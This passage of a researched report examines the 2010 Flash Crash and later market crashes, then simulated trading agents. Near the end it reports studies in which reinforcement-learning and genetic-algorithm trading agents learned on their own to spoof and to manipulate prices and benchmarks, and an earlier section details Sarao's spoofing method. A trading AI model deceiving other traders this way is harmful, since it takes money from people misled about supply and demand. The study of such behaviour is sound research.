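- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it ended.

An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day would therefore have to finish within about 500 contracts of zero, and during the day its position would usually have to stay within about 50 contracts of its final level. The formula for the third test is

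(1/3) Σ √[(1/405) Σ ((Nₜ − N₄₀₅) / V)²] ≤ 0.5%

where Nₜ is the account's position after t minutes of the 405-minute trading day and V is its volume that day. The inner sum covers the minutes of each day and the outer sum covers the three days. Kirilenko and colleagues called the 16 most active accounts that passed all three tests high-frequency traders, and the others market makers. They kept these labels for 6 May regardless of how the accounts behaved during the crash.

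The 16 accounts did about 34% of trading on the earlier days and 29% on 6 May. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never held more than about 1,500, so the two groups could absorb only a small part of a sell order for 75,000 contracts. Long-term investors or arbitrageurs had to buy the rest.

Kirilenko and colleagues then compared each group's trading with price changes, second by second. High-frequency traders tended to buy in the same second that prices rose and sell when they fell, and this pattern did not change significantly as the market collapsed. The market makers' pattern did change, but they kept the contracts they had bought early in the crash until after the pause. The high-frequency traders, following their usual pattern, sold about 2,000 of theirs before the pause, when the market had very few buyers left.

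The records also suggest that high-frequency traders made money by buying just before the price rose. On the three days before the crash, they made 58% of the aggressive purchases among the last 100 contracts sold at the best ask before it rose, compared with 34% of aggressive purchases overall. Just after the ask rose, their share was 15%. In the second after they were net buyers, the price rose by an average of 17% of a tick, the smallest possible price change, or about $2 a contract.

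Kirilenko and colleagues interpret this as fast traders buying from slower ones who have not yet updated their prices. A program could do this by predicting what other traders are about to do, or by reacting faster to public information. The records contain only completed trades, not the orders that traders changed or cancelled, so they don't show which method the programs used.

Kirilenko and colleagues softened their conclusion about blame over time. In 2011, they wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the 2014 version of the paper, they wrote that these traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the published version, they report only that high-frequency traders' pattern of trading did not change, and they warn against drawing causal conclusions from the comparison with prices.

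It is still fairly clear that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash, because they were buying when the large sale began and their holdings were small compared with it. The regulators' account agrees with this paper but doesn't independently confirm it, because the regulators relied partly on a preliminary version of the paper and all four of its authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

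### The large seller and the missing buyers

The regulators' staff put the large order at the centre of their explanation, and their figures make this plausible. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their positions sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The algorithm sold about 35,000 of the 80,000. Without its sales, long-term buying and selling would have roughly balanced.

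But this calculation assumes that everyone else would have traded the same amounts. Some buyers may have come in only because the algorithm had made the contracts cheap, and some sellers may have sold because they saw the price falling. Together, the other sellers also sold more than the algorithm did. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". He pointed to the nervous market and the lack of buyers as well as the order.

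Sources also disagree about how aggressively the algorithm sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that it only placed offers and waited for buyers, which would usually move the price less than selling straight into the bids. But according to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found from the seller's own records that half of its sell orders were limit orders and half were market orders.

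The seller's actions alone do not explain the shortage of buyers. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed in 2011 that market makers had withdrawn because of order-flow toxicity, the risk of trading with better-informed traders. If a market maker buys from someone who has correctly predicted a fall in price, it loses money when the price drops.

Their measure, VPIN, divides trading into blocks of equal volume and estimates the imbalance between buying and selling in each block. If sellers initiated the trades for 7,000 of a block's 10,000 contracts and buyers initiated the rest, the imbalance is 4,000/10,000, or 0.4. VPIN is the average imbalance over recent blocks. It was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, so the explanation fits the withdrawal of buyers before 2:32. It also suggests that regulators could have seen trouble coming.

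Andersen and Bondarenko later disputed this, finding that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that most of its apparent ability to predict volatility came from its mechanical link with trading intensity. Busy markets are often volatile, so a measure that mainly reflects busy trading would add little to what trading volume already shows. Toxicity may still have driven market makers away, but VPIN is not good evidence that it did.

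### Markets that stopped helping one another

A third paper, Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash*, attributes the crash to a breakdown in arbitrage between markets. Normally, a large seller of E-mini contracts indirectly reaches buyers in other markets. When the futures become cheap relative to SPY, arbitrageurs buy them and sell SPY to investors who want shares. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has to rely on the few buyers in the futures market, and the same order moves the price much further.

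According to INSEAD Knowledge, prices in different venues were no longer aligned just before the crash, and the shares that first showed this breakdown were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their timing evidence suggestive. Arbitrage might have stopped because prices had become too unreliable for it, in which case the breakdown would be a symptom of the trouble rather than its cause.

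This appears to conflict with the regulators' account, in which arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares. Trading firms told the regulators that they were still buying E-mini contracts and selling shares in the minutes before the pause. Both accounts could be partly right if some firms continued this arbitrage while others stopped, or if arbitrage spread the fall at first and then became too weak to bring in enough buyers. In the second case, the seller would have been cut off from the other markets only after arbitrage weakened.

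A breakdown in arbitrage would also make the crash more expensive for the seller. Menkveld and Yueshen found that such an event can be extremely costly for a seller. The algorithm sold about $1.9 billion of contracts before the pause, so each 1% that the crash took off their average price cost the fund and its investors about $19 million.

### Sarao's false orders

In 2015, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' home near Heathrow Airport in London. They accused him of spoofing the market for years, including on the day of the crash. On 9 November 2016, he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing. According to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), he was the second person convicted of criminal spoofing in US futures markets.

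The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) describes his main program, which usually placed five large sell orders at different prices above the best ask. The nearest was typically at least two ticks away. Whenever the best ask moved, the program moved all the orders by the same amount, usually within half a second, so they stayed visible but were always unlikely to be filled.

Sarao had other ways to keep his orders from being filled. One program added one contract to his order whenever someone else placed an order behind it at the same price, which sent his order to the back of the queue. He also manually placed orders at the best price for 2,000 contracts, the largest size the exchange allowed, and cancelled most of those orders within two seconds.

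These orders made money only if other traders reacted to them. The exchange showed everyone the ten best price levels on each side of the order book, but not who had placed the orders. Suppose each side has 5,000 contracts, and Sarao adds 1,250 to the sell side. His orders now make up 20% of that side, and the book appears to contain 25% more selling than buying. A program that uses this imbalance to predict the next price move may lower its quotes or sell, which lets Sarao buy at a lower price.

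Sarao was probably relying on other people's algorithms to react, at least to his 2,000-contract orders, because few people could have read such an order, decided what to do and traded within two seconds. The plea agreement refers only to "other market participants" reacting, so some of them may have been people.

Sarao admitted activating the main program about 3,653 times between January 2010 and April 2014, and making at least $9.7 million from it. That is around $2,650 per activation, or what a trader would save by buying about 210 contracts one tick cheaper. His four methods together made at least $12.9 million. Prosecutors originally accused him of making $40 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flash Crash Trader Sarao Pleads Guilty to Spoofing* (2016).

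### Whether Sarao contributed to the crash

On 6 May, Sarao switched on his main program about 14 times and used it to place about 85 false orders. While it was running, these orders made up more than 20% of the sell side on average. The statement of facts in his plea agreement doesn't say that Sarao's conduct caused or contributed to the crash, although National Law Review and Fortune both say it contributed. The statement also lists the two previous days among those on which he used the program, and there was no flash crash on either day.

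Those who think Sarao contributed to the crash argue that his fake sell orders scared off buyers when they were most needed. Experts working for the CFTC and the Department of Justice concluded that large imbalances between buy and sell orders significantly affect later prices, even when the orders are some distance from the best price. On this view, Sarao helped create the thin market into which the algorithm sold.

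Aldrich and colleagues tested this using every change to the E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders had piled up in the hour before the crash, but only at prices well away from the best ask, as one would expect from Sarao's program. But across a variety of sample days, imbalances this deep in the book had almost no relationship with later price changes. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without him, and that the large sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain it. Even if his orders did trigger the crash, they argued, nobody, including him, could have foreseen it.

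Sarao's profits are some evidence that his orders affected prices, but he needed only a small effect each time. One tick was about 0.025% of the price, whereas the E-mini fell by more than 5%, or over 200 ticks, in four and a half minutes. An order that reliably moves the price by a tick may do very little in a crash.

Aldrich and colleagues also acknowledged a gap in their case, which is that nobody could rule out afterwards that some algorithms were looking for imbalances deep in the order book and reacting in a way that drove slower traders out of the market. If this happened only under stress, an average over ordinary days could easily fail to show it. Sarao seems unlikely to have been the main cause, but he may have made the market somewhat more fragile.

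### Which programs modelled other traders

Most of the programs with a known role in the crash did not need an opponent model.

| Program or order | What it responded to | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|
| Waddell & Reed's execution algorithm | Recent trading volume | None |
| Arbitrage programs | Price gaps between markets | Not needed |
| Market makers' automatic pauses | Large price moves | Not needed |
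| Stop-loss orders | Price | None |
| High-frequency traders' programs | Unknown, but they often traded just before price changes | Possible |
| Sarao's main program | The best ask | None |
| Programs that reacted to Sarao's orders | Standing orders in the book | Probably a crude one |

Sarao's program only followed the best ask. Sarao himself predicted how others would react and decided when to switch the program on. The programs he deceived probably did more modelling than his own, because they treated standing orders as a sign of what others would do.

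The crash is therefore good evidence that simple programs can cause serious damage together, even when their owners are only trying to hedge, limit losses or keep their holdings small. It is much weaker evidence about agents that model other participants. The clearest case of such modelling involved a person, and his effect on the crash is disputed. The high-frequency traders may have been predicting other people's orders, as some of their counterparts in Sweden probably did a year or more later. But even the confidential account records can't show whether they were, because they cover which accounts traded and when, not how their programs made decisions.

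## Other crashes and trading failures since 2010

Accounts of market accidents often conflate three kinds of failure. Faulty software or human error can send orders that nobody intended. Liquidity can vanish, so that fairly ordinary orders move prices much further than usual. Someone can also deliberately exploit how other people's algorithms behave. One episode can combine several of these, as the crash of 6 May 2010 may have.

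The table covers seven later episodes. "Not needed" means that simple reactions to prices, news or the firm's own positions could have produced the move, although some of the programs may still have had opponent models.

| Episode | Trigger | Algorithms involved | Price move | Known losses | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Old code on one server | Knight's order router | More than 10% in 37 shares, within 45 minutes | Over $460 million, by Knight | None |
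| False AP tweet, 23 April 2013 | A hacked Twitter account | Probably programs that read headlines or followed prices | About 1% in US shares, for a few minutes | No reliable total | Not needed |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | Unknown | High-speed firms' programs | Ten-year yield down 0.16 percentage points and most of the way back in under 12 minutes | No total | Unknown |
| US shares and funds, 24 August 2015 | Heavy selling around the opening | Stop-loss orders and market makers' programs | 7.8% in SPY, and 36% to 50% in some funds, mostly within minutes | No total, but people who sold funds early lost heavily | Not needed |
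| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Heavy selling of unknown origin | Option hedging, stop-loss orders and market makers' programs | Almost 9% in 38 seconds, mostly reversed within minutes | No total, and nothing material at the largest institutions | Not needed |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | A typing error | An execution algorithm | Just over 4% in European shares, within five minutes | $48 million, by Citigroup | None |
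| Cryptocurrencies, 10 October 2025 | A US threat of new tariffs on China | Exchanges' programs for closing loss-making positions | More than 10% in bitcoin within hours, and far more in some smaller tokens | Unknown, though exchanges closed positions worth about $19 billion | Not needed |

### Knight Capital's order router

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a mistake on one of its servers cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

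Knight's router received customers' orders and sent smaller orders to exchanges until it had filled each one. The router still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

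In July 2012, Knight updated the router to handle small investors' orders under a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the software to seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. When orders carrying the marker arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg.

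The faulty code processed 212 customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades for each order. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back.

Knight missed several chances to prevent or limit this. Before the market opened, one of its systems sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares went into an account with a limit of $2 million, but exceeding the limit did not stop the router. Senior staff saw the positions growing but could not quickly tell where they came from. While looking for the fault, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which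 started Power Peg on those servers too.

The final loss was about 7% of the value of the unwanted positions. Knight probably caused much of it by moving prices against itself. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. The router kept buying as its orders pushed prices up and kept selling as they pushed prices down, and Knight then had to undo the trades. The error gave some investors worse prices and others better ones.

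This was a software failure in a market that otherwise worked. The router did not model other traders or even keep count of its own trades. Other firms may have detected the strange orders and traded ahead of them, but the SEC investigated Knight's controls, not the firms that traded with it.

Knight had a smaller accident earlier, in October 2011, when its programs quoted prices from leftover test data as trading opened and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send mistaken orders. The losses of August 2012 left Knight short of capital, and its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, in July 2013. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) had brought under its rule on brokers' access to markets.

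### A false report from a hacked account

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press news agency and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share indices fell by about 1% and recovered within minutes, as it became clear that the report was false.

This is a borderline flash crash, because a 1% fall would have been unsurprising if the news had been true. Programs that read headlines probably sold first, and programs that follow prices may have added to the selling. People could also read the tweet and sell. It is unclear how much of the selling each group did, but none of them needed an opponent model.

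The hackers deceived the market deliberately, but there is no public evidence that they traded on the fall. If they had sold index futures beforehand, they would have exploited the predictable reactions of programs that read the news. Wellman has warned about software agents that use the same method, hacking accounts to report false events.

### A price spike in US government bonds

On the morning of 15 October 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 2.02% to 1.86% in just over six minutes. Five minutes later it was back at 1.99%. A bond's price rises when its yield falls, so the price jumped by roughly 1.4% and then fell. Over the day, the yield moved within a range of 0.37 percentage points. The range had been wider on only three days since 1998, each after a major policy announcement.

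Staff from five US agencies investigated, using confidential records of who had traded. The U.S. Department of the Treasury published their findings in 2015 as *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014*, which identifies no single cause. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but a surprise of that size would normally lower the yield by only 0.02 percentage points. The staff found no exceptionally large trade during the spike, and stop-loss orders played little part.

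They did find a shortage of standing orders around the time of the spike. The order book for ten-year bonds held about a fifth of its usual amount, while trading volume rose to between six and ten times its average. Banks that normally made markets widened their spreads and for brief periods offered almost nothing for sale. High-speed firms trading their own money kept their spreads narrow but offered smaller amounts.

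These high-speed firms made almost three-quarters of the trades in ten-year bonds while the price was rising. Some of their algorithms acted as market makers and sold to buyers, while others bought aggressively. The aggressive trades mostly added to positions the firms already had, which is evidence against an explanation the staff considered, that market makers were only replacing bonds they had just sold. As a group, the firms ended with nearly the same holdings as before, so some of their programs were in effect buying from others in the group.

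Sometimes both programs belonged to the same firm. During the rise, 14.9% of trading in ten-year bonds had the same firm on both sides, compared with 5.6% on ordinary days. Trading with oneself can be illegal if the aim is to mislead, and the staff made no finding on this. A more innocent explanation is that these firms ran several algorithms at once without coordinating them, and the algorithms failed to predict each other's trades.

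The reversal gives a better hint of opponent modelling. As the price of 30-year bond futures rose, some large sell orders came within the ten price levels that the exchange showed to traders, and the price turned at about the same time. Most of those orders never traded. Programs that treat standing sell orders as a sign of future selling may have reacted to them, much as some probably reacted to Sarao's false orders. But the timing could be a coincidence, and programs that simply followed the price could have produced most of the spike.

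The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives no estimate of losses. The trading platforms the staff examined didn't cancel or adjust any trades, so anyone who bought near the top had to accept the price.

### US shares and funds in August 2015

Before the New York exchanges opened on Monday 24 August 2015, E-mini futures had already fallen 5%, the most the rules allowed at that hour, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the summary of the SEC's research, gives the rest of the timeline. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it was above its opening price, and it finished the day down 4.2%, so the brief crash, like the one in 2010, came on a day when the market also fell overall.

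Large companies' shares fell sharply more often than those of small companies. Of the 41 largest companies, 21 (51%) had share price falls of at least 10% at some point, compared with 30% of more than 4,000 others. In the minutes after the opening, trading in the largest companies' shares was more than five times its normal volume, while standing orders near the best price had shrunk by more than 70%. Trading relative to those orders was therefore more than 16 times its usual level.

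Exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but trade like a single one, fell furthest. *Mini Flash Crash Bites Some ETFs* lists three funds that fell by 36%, 42% and roughly 50%. The fund that fell by 42% held the shares in the S&P 500, an index that fell far less.

Arbitrage programs would normally buy a fund that was so much cheaper than the shares it held. But it was hard to calculate what a fund was worth, because many of those shares had not yet opened on their main exchange. By 9:35, the New York Stock Exchange had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. Late openings can't be the whole explanation, because InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* notes that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 was also extremely volatile, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time.

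Investors with stop-loss orders were the clearest losers. InvestmentNews describes a financial adviser, Mr Feight, whose orders were meant to sell after a 15% fall but sold only after a 30% fall. On a $10,000 holding, the sale would have raised $7,000 instead of $8,500. An investor without a stop-loss order could have waited for the recovery.

People disagreed about whether these orders caused the crash or were only affected by it. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016) names the rival explanations in its title. The SEC's figures are consistent with both, showing a surge of selling by people or programs that paid little attention to price, but also very few standing orders in the market before much of that selling arrived. Neither explanation requires trading algorithms to have modeled other participants.

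### Sterling in the middle of the night

Shortly after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell almost 9% against the dollar in 38 seconds. The most detailed account is *The sterling ‘flash event’ of 7 October 2016* (2017), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. The prices below come from one of the main trading platforms.

| London time | Event |
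|---|---|
| 00:07:03 | Heavy selling begins, with the pound at $1.2600 |
| 00:07:11 | The pound reaches $1.2494 after £252 million of trades |
| 00:07:13 | The *Financial Times* publishes an article on France's demand for tough Brexit talks |
| 00:07:15 | The pound is at $1.24, and the Chicago exchange pauses trading in sterling futures for ten seconds |
| 00:07:34 | The pound reaches $1.20, and several platforms have no bids left |
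| 00:07:41 | The pound trades at $1.1491, its low |
| 00:08–00:09 | Trades take place between $1.20 and $1.22 |
| About 00:20 | The price settles about 2.2% below where it began |

Early reports blamed the article, but the selling began ten seconds before it appeared, and the French president's remarks were already public. The market worked well for the first few seconds, and spreads hardly changed even though almost everyone who traded aggressively was selling. It broke down after the pound reached $1.24.

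The BIS thinks banks' hedging of currency options played an important part. Suppose a client has bought the right to sell a bank £100 million at $1.24 per pound. The bank loses money if the pound falls, so it protects itself by selling some pounds in advance. For example, with invented amounts, it might need to have sold £40 million with the pound at $1.26, £65 million at $1.22 and £90 million at $1.18. Any bank hedging this kind of option has to sell more as the price falls, as a momentum program would, even if it expects the price to recover.

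Some options make this more abrupt because they begin or end when the exchange rate touches a set level. A bank can then need to sell a large amount at once. Banks often automate such hedging, and the programs may sell even when there are few buyers.

UK supervisors collected data from 12 of the most active banks. Option hedging and clients' orders, including stop-loss orders, could have required these banks to sell about £3.5 billion as the pound fell from its starting price to its low. Traders exchanged only a little more than £2 billion on the two main venues in the ten minutes around the crash. The pressure to sell was greatest as the pound passed $1.24, where trading broke down, and it levelled off near the prices where the fall ended. This match is good evidence that hedging made the crash worse, but weaker evidence of how much hedging took place, because the figures show what banks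 might have needed to sell rather than what they sold.

The time of day also mattered. In data from the days before the crash, an extra 10 pips (a pip is a hundredth of a cent) of price movement within a minute was associated with a spread 0.3 pips wider during the day, but 2.0 pips wider around midnight. These rough estimates imply that spreads in the first minute of the crash were about as wide as one would expect at night after such a large move, but then became much wider than the time of day could explain.

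By then, many market makers had stopped quoting, for two minutes to half an hour. Some of their programs stopped because they relied on futures prices, which they lost when the exchange paused trading. Others stopped when losses or price gaps passed a preset limit, and many needed a person's approval to restart. The staff on duty in Asia were often less experienced in trading sterling and were allowed to take less risk.

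The BIS found no material losses at any institution important enough to threaten the financial system, but smaller traders could still lose a lot. Someone whose stop-loss order sold £100,000 at the low received about $8,300 less than it was worth at 00:20. Banks and clients later cancelled or repriced some trades, but only where they had agreed to do so or their contracts allowed it, and there is no public total.

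A trader who could guess where the banks would have to sell might have deliberately pushed the pound towards those levels. This would be predatory trading with an opponent model. According to The Irish Times' *What caused October’s sterling flash crash?*, regulators had been looking at the activity of a Japan-based Citigroup trader, and the bank said its trading operations had functioned appropriately in a thin market. BIS could not rule out abuse or a mistaken order, but found little or no hard data to support either. It was not well placed to find a culprit, because its trading data were anonymous and it did not investigate individual conduct.

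Other currencies had crashed under similar conditions. In January 2016, the South African rand fell by about 8% in ten minutes, also at a quiet hour. Stop-loss orders and option hedging probably made that fall worse too. On 24 August 2015, about 20 minutes before the New York stock exchanges opened, the New Zealand dollar fell by about 10% against the yen in two minutes and recovered within 35 minutes. The Swiss franc's 41% jump in January 2015 was different because Switzerland's central bank had just stopped limiting the currency's value. Quiet hours alone can't explain all of these sudden moves, since the price spike in US government bonds came at one of the busiest times of day.

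### Citigroup's mistyped order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed this value into the field for the number of units. Each unit cost several thousand dollars, so the order came to $444 billion.

The order system produced 711 warnings in one pop-up window, which displayed only the first 18 unless the trader scrolled down. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the UK regulator responsible for the safety of banks, 65 of the warnings were blocks that a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the rest. The blocks stopped $248 billion of the order, and after a few more rejections, $189 billion went to an execution algorithm.

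That algorithm aimed for the volume-weighted average price over the rest of the day, so it began by selling small pieces of the order, which probably prevented a far worse crash. Other controls suspended orders worth $163 billion while the algorithm was running. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled what was left about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what the algorithm had received.

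Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. The timing makes it very likely that the sales started the fall, but other traders' reactions and a UK public holiday may have made it worse. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the notices give no figure for other investors' losses.

Citigroup's monitoring failed to trace the problem. While the order was running, staff made internal enquiries and checked the news to find out why prices were falling. The team on duty received 284 alerts about the order and passed none of them on. Another team e-mailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it.

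This was a human error that weak controls allowed into the market. The execution algorithm followed its instructions and did not model other traders. Like Knight, Citigroup had received earlier warnings. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the bank's trading controls. Its New York desk had limited the total size of a basket since 2013, but its London desk had no such limit. The Bank of England put the two regulators' combined fines at £61.6 million.

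### Forced sales of cryptocurrency in October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Many traders had borrowed to bet on rising prices. As prices fell, the programs that exchanges use to close such bets began selling.

Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin, and the exchange requires collateral worth at least 5% of the position. If the price falls by 5.3%, the trader's own money shrinks to about $470, which is less than 5% of the roughly $9,470 position. The exchange's program then sells the bitcoin, which is called liquidation. That sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next liquidation. The same loop of forced sales affects funds with borrowed money, but a crypto trader may have less than a second to find more collateral.

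If the program can't find enough buyers, some exchanges close other customers' winning bets to balance the books. This is called auto-deleveraging, and it can hurt careful traders. Suppose a market maker owns $1 million of a token on one exchange and has bet the same amount against it on another, so the two positions cancel out. If the second exchange closes the winning bet halfway through a crash, the market maker is left with $1 million of a falling token and has a good reason to sell it and stop quoting.

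Some collateral also lost value. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, traded far below that on Binance, a large exchange, while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had pledged USDe on Binance suddenly had too little collateral, so more positions closed. Binance later compensated some of these customers.

The widely quoted total of about $19 billion is the size of the positions that exchanges closed, not the amount that traders lost. If those traders had put up a tenth of each position, as in the example, they had about $1.9 billion of their own money at stake, but the actual average share is unknown. Traders who had bet on falling prices gained from the other side of the same contracts, although auto-deleveraging limited some of those gains.

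A liquidation program uses only the price and its own customers' collateral, so it has no opponent model, but others can easily model its behaviour. Many traders borrow in round multiples, so the prices at which they will have to sell are fairly predictable, and a few platforms make large positions public. A predator in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's sense would need little more information. Some traders suspected that someone had deliberately targeted the way Binance valued USDe, but the suspicious timing doesn't prove this, since a general panic would also have hit the weakest collateral first.

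### Deliberate exploitation and reports of AI-agent crashes

None of the seven episodes proves that anyone made money by predicting other people's algorithms. Knight and Citigroup sent orders by mistake, and a shortage of standing orders explains much of what happened to US government bonds, US shares and sterling. The best-documented exploitation happened outside these episodes, when Sarao spoofed the E-mini market and the Peraire-Bueno brothers baited sandwich bots, and in both cases people rather than algorithms did the modelling.

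This contrast may partly reflect what investigators could see. Sarao described his methods in a guilty plea, and the brothers' trades were on a public blockchain. A firm that sold ahead of the banks' hedging in October 2016 would have left no such record. The evidence therefore supports the claim that mistakes and missing liquidity are enough to cause crashes, but it can't establish how often someone also exploited them.

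Technology vendors' blogs describe two more recent crashes supposedly caused by AI agents, a "February Wick" and an "Agent Flash Crash" in March 2026. No regulator or established news outlet appears to have confirmed either one, and vendors may gain from making the danger seem urgent. A large crash would show up in public price records, so the lack of confirmation is a good reason to doubt that these events happened as described.

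## What learning agents do in simulated markets

Records of real crashes rarely show how the programs involved made their decisions. In a simulated market, researchers can read an agent's memory, see every order and rerun the same trading day with one thing changed. But they also choose the other traders and how those traders behave, so a result may depend on conditions that no real market has.

### Q-learning and planning

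Many of these experiments use Q-learning, the form of reinforcement learning in which an agent keeps a table of expected payoffs. An entry Q(s, a) estimates the total profit from taking action a in market state s and then acting as well as possible afterwards. After each trade, the agent updates one entry:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + ρ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the agent has just made, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry for that state. The number α sets how much weight the newest experience gets, and ρ sets how much the agent values later profits. Both lie between 0 and 1.

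Suppose α is 0.1, ρ is 0.9 and the entry for buying after a price fall is 50. The price falls, and the agent buys, makes a profit of 20 and reaches a state whose best entry is 60. Based on this trade, the estimated value of buying is 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74. That entry rises to 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 74 = 52.4, and all the others stay the same.

Profits from later trades are slow to raise the table entries for the actions that led to them. Suppose an agent buys, waits and then sells, and receives a profit of 100 only at the sale. If all entries start at zero, the first attempt raises only the entry for selling, to 10. The second attempt raises the entry for waiting to 0.9, and the third raises the entry for buying to about 0.08. The agent needs many more attempts to learn that the purchase is worthwhile.

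An agent that plans also has a model of how its actions change the state. Once this model includes the path from buying, through waiting, to a profitable sale, the agent can work backwards and immediately value the purchase at 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81. Goldstein calls this kind of agent "AI planning" or "coupled Q-learning". If the model predicts how prices respond to the agent's trades, it partly predicts what other traders will do, so it can serve as a crude opponent model.

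### Single agents that learned to manipulate

In *Learning Unfair Trading* (2015), Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard used reinforcement learning to study spoofing and pinging (sending small orders to find out whether larger ones are hidden). They modeled manipulation as a series of decisions by a trader who sees all or only part of the market's state, and examined what makes manipulation attractive. Because they built both strategies into the model, their work helps explain when spoofing is profitable, but not whether an agent would discover spoofing by itself.

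Byrd tested this more directly in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He placed a hand-written spoofing program in a simulated market with many other agents, and trained a second program to recognise its behaviour. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded only for profit. This agent learned to spoof without prompting and settled on spoofing as the most profitable strategy.

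In the last stage, Byrd used the recogniser to change the rewards the agent perceived and the actions it selected. The agent then avoided spoofing and still made a profit, though a smaller one. This suggests that a designer can discourage manipulation without defining it exactly, if examples are available. However, an agent could learn a kind of spoofing that the recogniser misses, so researchers have studied detection and evasion together.

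Byrd's agent learned to spoof in a simulation without being instructed to deceive anyone and without needing an opponent model. FMSB describes much the same behavior as a conceptual possibility. But spoofing is profitable only if other traders react to standing orders, so the result depends on the simulation including such traders. Sarao's profits suggest that real markets include them too.

An agent can also profit from manipulation while losing money on its trades. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a reference price calculated from recent trades. Suppose an agent holds contracts that gain $100,000 for every dollar the benchmark rises. If it loses $20,000 on overpriced purchases that raise the benchmark by 50 cents, its contracts gain $50,000 and it comes out $30,000 ahead.

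Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman simulated benchmark manipulation in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2023). One trader held outside contracts whose value depended on the benchmark, while the many others held none and followed simple, partly random rules. The researchers tested both simple manipulative rules and strategies learned through reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained more than enough on its outside contracts to make up for it. Those gains come at the expense of the people on the other side of the contracts, who may not trade in that market at all.

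These agents could learn to manipulate prices only because their orders affected prices during training. *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (2020) shows how much this matters using a genetic algorithm, which tests many strategies, keeps the most profitable and creates new ones by combining and randomly changing them. Each strategy consisted of 800 trading decisions in a market with 900 other simulated traders, who judged the asset partly by its value and partly by its recent returns.

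The agent's best strategy raised the price early on, which later led other traders to expect larger gains, even though the agent had caused the rise. The agent did not discover manipulation when it learned from a fixed record of past prices, a method called backtesting, because its orders could not change those prices. A firm that trains an agent only on historical data would therefore be less likely to produce a manipulative one by accident, though the agent could still learn to manipulate if it kept learning after deployment.

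### A market with several learning speculators

The agents described so far had no other learning agent to cooperate with. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put several learning agents in the same market. Each period, the participants trade a new asset whose value becomes known at the end.

| Participant | What it knows | What it does |
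|---|---|---|
| Two or more speculators | The asset's value | Learn how much to buy or sell |
| Noise traders | Nothing useful about the value | Buy or sell random amounts |
| Information-insensitive investors | The average value of such assets | Buy when the price is below that average and sell when it is above |
| Market maker | The combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, and how much the investors would trade at each price | Sets the price |

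A speculator that buys x units at price p makes a profit of (v − p) × x, where v is the asset's value. The market maker chooses the price that minimises the expected value of

(y + z)² + θ(p − v)²

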